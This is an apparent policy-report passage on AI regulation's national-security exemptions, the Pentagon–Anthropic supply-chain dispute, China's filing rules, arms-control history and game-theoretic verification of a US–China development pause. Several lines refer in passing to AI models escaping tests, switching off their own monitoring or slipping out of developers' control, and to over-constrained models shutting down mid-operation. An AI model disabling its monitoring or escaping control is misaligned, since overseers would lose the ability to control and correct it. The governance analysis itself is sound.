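The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Article 2, this exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers contractors as well as the ministries they work for.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If Heron's developer sells a system built on Heron to a defence ministry and to hospitals, Recital 24 keeps that system within the Act. A military system also comes under the Act if the police later use it for ordinary law enforcement. But if a ministry trains its own model and uses it only for defence, the Act does not apply to that model, even if it is as capable as Heron and as likely to escape from a test.

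The military exemption mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a company that supplies a model only to a ministry might still have to meet the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. In practice, the Commission would struggle to demand test results for a model that a member state had classified, because the article containing the exemption also preserves member states' powers over national security.

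The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. A party also doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. The convention leaves it to others, such as human rights courts, to check that a state meets these conditions.

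The California and New York laws bind only nongovernmental persons, so a model trained by a federal laboratory would fall outside both. A company that works for the government is still a developer under SB 53, but it can disclose less. It may redact material to protect national security, and the statute does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. An agency can therefore in effect create an exemption by contract, without the California legislature's approval. For example, if the Pentagon ordered a special version of Heron under a contract that forbade the company to reveal that the version exists, the company could argue that it need not publish a transparency report on it.

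Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a military system's weaknesses would help an enemy, and few state officials have the clearance to read about them. But these are reasons not to publish, and the European exemption also removes the duties to test a system and reduce its risks. A law could keep those duties and let auditors with security clearances check that they are met.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

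The US government buys frontier models, tests some of them before release and can take them off the market, as the export controls on Mythos and Fable showed. As a customer, it may want a developer to drop a restriction that a safety regulator would want kept.

That conflict became public in February 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

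In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

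Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws.

According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the uses that Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a say in military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post that MeriTalk quoted that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

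Anthropic says it accepts that the military makes military decisions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stressed that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But the company considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Anthropic said the department's last contract draft "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

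Two courts have since reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces much of the difference to the wording of the two laws.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
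| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | The designation stands |

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court's majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. The district court had examined what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model after delivery. The majority still thought it enough that the company trains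 the models and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the surviving designation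 remains in force in the meantime, and contractors must treat it as binding in their Pentagon work.

No party to the case disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but the designation also keeps other contractors from using Claude in covered defence work. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, though part of the loss may come from the wider ban that the district court blocked. Even a $1 billion loss would be a thousand times California's maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. A developer that compares the two figures will conclude that it can lose far more money by keeping a safety restriction than by breaking a safety law.

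OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to principles OpenAI published in July, its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the Pentagon accepted nearly the same limits from OpenAI, the limits alone can't explain why it blacklisted Anthropic. But two contracts can use similar words and still differ on who decides a doubtful case, which is what the Pentagon says the dispute was about.

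The government's roles also overlap at the National Security Agency. Its director decides which models qualify for the voluntary tests created in June. News reports cited by the district court indicate that the agency had begun using Mythos by April, although the Pentagon had labelled its maker a security risk a month earlier. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, which makes it a good tester. But an agency that wants to use a model's hacking abilities has a reason to get the model early, and perhaps to keep quiet about what it can do. A tester in a department that doesn't buy the models would avoid this conflict, but it might have to borrow the NSA's experts.

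### China's filing rules

China's government regulates generative AI, invests in it and uses it. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This is legally a filing, but in practice the company waits for the CAC to accept it before launching the service, so it works much like a licence to release. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

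For the assessment, a technical standard from early 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Its model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled harmless ones. Eight of the risks concern what the standard calls core socialist values, such as content that undermines national unity. Most of the rest concern discrimination, unfair business practices and the rights of individuals. These tests reveal little about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

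The government says the rules balance development with security and protect citizens' rights. The text does direct agencies to encourage innovation and the sharing of computing power. Critics abroad see the rules as censorship. Both descriptions fit the standard, which covers insults to the state as well as breaches of privacy.

The rules do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Military laboratories and companies that keep their best models in-house therefore file nothing. The state also has a financial stake in the companies it supervises. In January 2025 state investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and a regulator that delays a favoured company's model works against another ministry's industrial policy.

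China's regulator still enforces its rules despite state sponsorship. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. China can probably compel an unwilling developer more easily than California can, but it has no independent court or opposition party that could force the government to restrain its own programmes.

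### Biopreparat

Other states can try to restrain a government by treaty, but the treaty may fail. The classic example is the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text, yet it was expanding its own weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines, and used it to hide much of the weapons research.

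Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Historians have reached similar totals.

The convention gave nobody the right to inspect. A state that suspected a breach could consult the other side or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could visit the plant to check. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues settled the question in a 1994 paper in *Science*, which mapped where the victims had been and showed that most had been in a narrow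 strip downwind of the plant.

Defectors revealed the programme's extent. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information to press for inspections, and they visited four sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials continued to deny the programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged it in 1992 and said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia then agreed to further visits, but it never opened its military biological sites, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years.

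The first senior insider reached the West 14 years after the convention entered into force, and Moscow took another three years to admit the breach. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, so a large staff doesn't guarantee a leak. Soviet employees needed permission to travel and faced severe punishment for talking. Someone with doubts in a closed military laboratory may have to leave the country before contacting a reporter, unlike an engineer in California.

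### Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and broke its commitments under it while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting the country. Under the safeguards Iraq had accepted, it declared its nuclear material and inspectors checked that none was missing. They went to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to count the reactor fuel, but they had no routine right to inspect other buildings on the site. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for an undeclared facility.

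After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. It did some of the research at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter, and built an industrial plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The inspectors correctly reported that the declared fuel was in place. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned a breakout, a secret advance that succeeds before others find out and respond. It intended to seize the declared fuel and build one bomb, but the Gulf War stopped the plan.

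After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July.

A simple formula explains why good inspections at Tuwaitha were not enough. Let p₁ be the detection probability for a breach at a declared site and p₂ the detection probability at an undeclared facility. A state that can choose where to cheat will choose the safer place, so the probability that matters is

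p = min(p₁, p₂)

If p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 5%, the state faces a 5% risk. Raising p₁ to 99% does not change that risk, but raising p₂ to 30% makes it six times as large.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in May 1997. The protocol mainly raises p₂. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and exports of listed equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice, and can take samples from surfaces, where traces of enriched uranium may remain for years. The agency can compare the declarations and inspection results with satellite images and trade records, and ask the state about any discrepancies.

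The protocol limits where inspectors can go. A state that can't give access to a place outside its declared sites may offer another way to answer the question. Joining the protocol is also voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, but a government with something to hide can refuse, as Iran did when it stopped applying the protocol in 2006 and again in 2021. A refusal at least gives other states a reason to look more closely at that country.

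### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990, and the country took them apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993.

He then invited the IAEA to inspect almost anything. Inspectors compared years of production records from the enrichment plant with the remaining uranium, visited the places where the bombs had been made and stored, and watched workers fill in the shafts dug for a test. They concluded the uranium amounts were consistent with the declaration, although the age of the records left some uncertainty.

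By then South Africa wanted inspectors to succeed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to end its isolation. It may also have preferred not to hand the bombs to its successor. Inspection let it prove that it had carried out a decision it had already made. The same inspectors and instruments would have revealed much less if the government had been hiding a seventh bomb and falsifying its records to conceal it.

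### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI shares some features with nuclear weapons and others with biological ones.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Mostly large and distinctive | Small; resemble vaccine plants | Large for the newest models, small for older abilities |
| Key suppliers | Few | Many | Few |
| Making another copy | Takes more uranium or plutonium | A sample can be grown | Takes a file transfer |
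| Civilian use of the same equipment | Limited | Extensive | Nearly total |

The features that frontier training shares with nuclear programmes make it easier to inspect. Satellites can detect a data centre large enough to train Heron, and other governments could count deliveries from the few chip makers, much as the IAEA uses reports of exported equipment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that rival projects are probably easy to observe as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so they have no interest in playing down the difficulty.

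A state can hide such a project better than a company can. It controls the records of its own power grid, can put a data centre on a military base, and can imprison employees who talk. It may also not need an undeclared facility. If it uses a third of a known commercial data centre for a secret run, the building will look the same in satellite images. That would repeat the problem at Tuwaitha, where inspectors visited the site but did not see the secret work. Chip counts would fail too if a state obtained enough smuggled chips or learned to make its own.

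The comparison with South Africa breaks down because an AI model can be copied. Uranium can't be duplicated, so inspectors could add up what the plant had produced and subtract what was left. At two bytes per parameter, Heron's parameters take up about 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive, so a government could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a copy in a safe. South Africa also destroyed its bomb designs, and inspectors could never be certain that nobody had kept a set. But a bomb design is useless without uranium, whereas a copied model is complete, and about 25 H100s have enough memory to run it.

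Inspectors can't tell from the hardware what it is used for, either. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it at an undeclared site is close to proof of a breach. But the same AI chips can be used to run a hospital's chatbot and plan cyberattacks on the same day. Biopreparat could hide its work in a similar way, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Inspectors of AI would therefore need evidence of what the chips had computed, which requires verification methods that the IAEA never had to develop.

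### How foreign secrecy weakens rules at home

A government doesn't need proof of a foreign programme to exempt its own. Suppose a defence ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is secretly training a military model. Its intelligence service looks for the project and finds nothing. If the service would have found a real project only 20% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to

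(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%

The search has hardly changed the estimate, so a minister who wants an exemption can still cite the rival. If the service had a 90% chance of finding a real project, the same empty search would reduce the chance that one exists to 4%. Better detection of foreign projects therefore makes domestic rules easier to defend.

Soviet scientists reasoned in a similar way. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. For two decades this mistaken belief had helped to justify the Soviet breach, and neither side had inspectors who could correct it.

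Both sides of the Pentagon's dispute now use the argument. In his January 2026 order, which put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, Hegseth rejected "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism". Amodei opened his refusal by affirming the need to use AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries". A company can use the same reasoning to ask for a faster review or a higher threshold, and an official who refuses risks being blamed if the rival's programme turns out to be real.

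Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which the US government runs a national project to develop advanced AI before anyone else. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because a central project can apply safeguards and keep the models from spreading. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. The government would also be the developer, so an order to stop would have to come from an authority that answers to the same president as the project.

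Suspicion of a foreign programme justifies only some of the exemptions requested because of it. It is a reason to avoid long delays before training, which could lose the country its lead, but also a reason for stricter rules on protecting a model's parameters, since a rival with a secret programme will also try to steal them. Incident reports are still useful in a race because a ministry that depends on a model needs to know if the model has switched off its own monitoring. A legislature could therefore exempt a military project from waiting periods and publication but keep its duties on security, testing and confidential reporting. The exemption could expire unless lawmakers with access to the secret evidence renew it.

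## When rival states would keep an agreement

A government that suspects a secret foreign programme has a reason to exempt its own programme from safety rules. An agreement between the two governments could remove that reason, but only if each expects the other to keep it. No court can compel either of them, so keeping the agreement has to be in each government's own interest. Repeated retaliation, which can hold two companies to a bargain, may come too late if one state gains a decisive lead by breaking the agreement.

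One detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The economist Li Gan set out a test that any such pause would have to meet.

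### The condition for restraint

Suppose that two states have agreed to pause and one of them considers advancing in secret. Let C be its payoff if both keep the agreement, R its payoff in an open race, and T its payoff from a successful breakout. If the other state finds out in time, it resumes its own development and the cheater gets R. If q is the probability that the secret advance escapes detection for long enough, restraint pays when

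C ≥ qT + (1 − q)R

which rearranges to

q ≤ (C − R) / (T − R)

The value of q depends on how good the monitoring is and how long the cheater needs. If monitoring would turn up m findings a month on average, at random times, and the cheater needs w months to overtake its rival, then

q = e^(−mw)

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses invented payoffs to work out when two rival states would keep an agreement to pause. Surviving is worth 1 to each state, and controlling the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

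| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It breaks out (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Restraint is therefore the better choice when q, the chance of escaping detection, is at most 1.5 / 2.2, or 68%, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter a breakout. If the cheater needs 12 months to break out, the monthly detection rate m needs to be only 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a continuing breach.

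A low chance of detection is enough to deter a state from breaking a working pause because the state has more to lose than to gain. A successful breakout raises its payoff by 0.7, while getting caught lowers it by 1.5. The expected gain and loss cancel out when the chance of getting caught is 32%.

But if a state tried anyway, it would still succeed about 68% of the time. The monitoring makes an attempt unattractive but doesn't do much to stop one, so it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or wants control more than Gan assumes. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, or 0.19 findings a month.

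The required detection probability of 32% is also sensitive to the payoffs, which Gan says no evidence can determine. If a breakout were worth 5 instead of 3.2, it would be about 63%.

### Why the agreement has a clock

Neither state will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example that gain is C − R, or 1.5, and monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each state 27m, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. Both would pay for the 0.032 needed at the start, but not for the 0.19 that would make a breakout unlikely to succeed. Even at 0.056, a breakout on the first day has a 51% chance of success.

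The monitoring needed then rises during the pause. Gan's follower starts six months behind the leader, which is within the range of current estimates for the best open-weight models. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress came from learning from the leader, and it gradually runs out of things to copy. But both states keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, so a secret programme that starts later, with more chips, closes it sooner.

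| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs (w) | Findings needed per month (m) | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Each state would get a payoff of 1.0 from racing. By month 24, the monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the pause is worth to them. They would keep the agreement until month 18.9 at the latest, well short of the five years in Plan A.

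Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both states also verify that they are doing the same amount of safety research, the pause becomes safer, C rises to 2.6, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The agreement ends because chips accumulate, so a treaty that capped each side's stock would delay this, though better algorithms could still shorten the time a cheater needs.

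More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline cost, the two could not begin an agreement.

Racing remains an equilibrium throughout, because neither state would gain by changing course alone. If the United States expects China to race, pausing gives it 1.0 if it detects China's racing in time and 0.6 if it does not, and it pays for the monitoring either way. Racing gives it 1.0 with certainty. The same is true for China. Monitoring makes a pause possible, but both governments still have to expect the pause to hold.

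These dates illustrate a mechanism and cannot predict how long a real treaty would last. In Gan's model, being overtaken is also a decisive loss. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Breaking out is worth T to the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to coerce the leader.

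### Fear without greed

Gan assumes that each government would most like to advance alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this is wrong for superintelligence. They accept the premises of Americans who want to race: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and put their own survival first. Even on those premises, they argue, the winner faces three dangers:

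- A rival that expects permanent defeat has reason to attack the project before it is finished, or to steal the model and with it the lead.
- A system that could overpower the armies of great powers would be just as dangerous to the state that built it if it escaped control. The rapid progress needed for such a lead would also leave little time to develop controls.
- The few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, which would end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

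If these dangers are large enough, T is no higher than C. The right-hand side of the breakout condition is then at least 1, so even a state certain it would never be caught gains nothing by cheating. Its only reason to race is fear that the other side is racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

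In one example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and an open race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. If x is the chance that the rival will race, the expected value of restraint is 10(1 − x) and that of racing is 2(1 − x) + x. Restraint is better as long as x is below about 89%. Verification is then much easier, because it only has to reassure states that already want to comply.

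In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) move from one game toward the other in steps. They start with the payoffs as they might look to a supporter of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as the best people in every mental field. They then lower the value of an open race because of catastrophic risks, and finally lower the value of racing alone because a lead may not bring domination.

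| Payoffs | C | R | T | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see them | 3 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| After counting catastrophic risks | 3 | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| After doubting that a lead brings domination | 3 | 1 | 3 | None |

They intend only the ranking of these numbers to matter, not the exact percentages. In the last row, a state that races alone does exactly as well as one that keeps the agreement, so the slightest suspicion of its rival would tip it toward racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

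The argument is weakest for governments that doubt the danger. If a leader thinks loss of control is a fantasy, T may be far above C, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Even a government that accepts the danger may not keep an agreement. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it will build its own.

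Leaders may also have different interests from their countries. An extreme concentration of power harms most citizens, but a leader who expects to hold that power could see it as a gain. The argument also covers only superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look nearly the same.

A government can't observe whether its rival believes it would gain more by breaking an agreement than by both sides keeping it. Monitoring strong enough to deter a rival that believes this will also reassure one that only fears being cheated, whereas monitoring designed only to reassure would fail to deter the first kind. It therefore seems safer to plan for a rival that expects to gain by breaking the agreement, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about both countries' interests.

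### What verification could show

Several weak monitoring methods can together be sufficient. If three independent methods would each find a breach once in 90 months on average, together they would find one every 30 months, which just meets Gan's requirement at the start of the pause.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal things that would help an attacker. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it can reveal, so the model probably understates the burden of monitoring.

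**Chip registers.** A register would track each advanced chip from the factory to a data centre, revealing missing chips and sites with undeclared chips. It would not show what the chips compute. Because few companies make these chips, states could start registering new ones fairly soon, and Nvidia's plan to verify the location of some customers' chips is a first step. Older chips would be harder to register, since smugglers may already have moved hundreds of thousands of them. A complete register would also show a rival how much computing power a state has and where, including at military sites.

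**Inspections.** Inspectors can count chips at a declared site with existing methods, but rival states have no routine procedure for checking records of what the chips have computed. Checking them would be the most revealing kind of inspection, because the records can also show training methods, military uses and the model itself. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors never need access to the military computers. Inspectors also need a way to look for undeclared sites, as Iraq showed.

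**Satellites and power use.** Governments can already watch for the construction, cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre. Using satellite images to check an agreement would expose few additional secrets, because rivals collect them anyway. Sharing detailed grid records would reveal more. Neither method can detect a forbidden training run inside a known data centre, and both would be much less useful if developers learned to spread a run over many small sites.

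A treaty could require each state to let employees report breaches to an international body in confidence. Employees can reveal things that satellites can't, such as the purpose of a computing run or the falsification of logs. But a state can keep even a huge staff silent for many years, as the Soviet Union did at Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program. Governments would also be reluctant to agree to such a rule, because an informant might hand over designs or military plans as well, which they would regard as espionage.

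The most ambitious proposal would build monitoring into the hardware. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe an extra processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that could let others verify what the chip has done or will do. In principle, the processor could confirm that a training run followed the agreed rules without revealing the model to the inspector.

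The two states would first have to trust the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a Chinese official would have good reason to suspect something similar in an American chip. A hidden flaw could leak secrets, and a rival might also use it to switch off a country's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the states design the device together and justify every design choice to each other. Alternatively, each state could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

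Factories would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the test would have a 63% chance of including at least one. It would almost certainly expose tampering with the 32,000 chips needed for a very large training run. But a state that already had a copy of Heron would need only 25 chips to run it, and tampering with that many would carry a 2.5% chance of discovery.

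In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought that states could introduce a basic version of the chip guarantee relatively quickly, using existing security components, and reach a very high degree of assurance given enough time. Commercial components have usually had to withstand much weaker attackers than a hostile government. States would still need a register of chips made without the guarantee, so this method can only supplement the others.

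### Answering a breach

Detection deters violations only if it has consequences. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty, which distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

In Gan's model, the response to a breakout is to resume the race, which a state can do without anyone's approval but which hurts that state too. The threat is believable only if the state would do better by racing than by continuing to wait. This is true in Gan's example, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Gan also tried the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather wait and lose than race, so the threat is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. A government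 that is very afraid of a race may therefore be unable to make a believable threat to start one. With these higher risks, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

Sanctions would add a penalty that falls mainly on the cheater. If they cost a state K once it is caught, the condition becomes

q ≤ (C − R + K) / (T − R + K)

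With K at 0.5, the detection probability needed in Gan's example falls from 32% to 26%. But a state can't raise K by threatening to withhold what it already withholds. The United States tightened its limits on advanced chips for China on 16 November 2026. The best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Threatening to stop those sales would therefore add little to K. Sanctions also take time to hurt, and a state that had already won a decisive lead could ignore them.

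Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed in 2025 that states deter each other from building superintelligence by being ready to disable any project that came close, first through covert sabotage, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. Barnett and Scher note that security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to look inside and do damage. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

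Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that such deterrence might buy time, but that it would become more dangerous as projects improved their defences, because once sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. The threat also depends on shared beliefs, because a government that sees nothing special about superintelligence may not realise that its data centre has become a target. Katzke and Futerman report that in one war game about AI, the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. They doubt that a treaty would need strikes to enforce it, since governments that understood the danger would not want to cheat. That argument depends on states actually facing a trust dilemma.

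False alarms make every response riskier. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and that monitoring flags 32% of real breaches but also 5% of innocent programmes. The chance that a flagged programme is a real breach is then

(0.05 × 0.32) / (0.05 × 0.32 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 25%

If a government fired missiles at every flagged data centre, three out of four strikes would hit a state that was complying with the agreement.

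Even a mild response can destroy an agreement if alarms are unreliable. Gan assumes that every finding is true. If compliant states instead faced a one-in-five chance that a false alarm would restart the race, keeping the agreement would be worth 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2, and the required detection probability would rise to 45%. The states would also gain less from the pause, so they would pay for at most 0.044 findings a month. Deterrence would require 0.051, so the agreement would fail on its first day.

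States could investigate an alarm before acting on it, but a cheater can use that time. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between finding a breach and restarting shortens the life of the agreement from 18.9 to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. Both sides would therefore benefit greatly from inspectors who could visit a suspicious site within days.

### The US–China dialogue

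The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. Officials discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xi and President Trump also agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

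According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the aims of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

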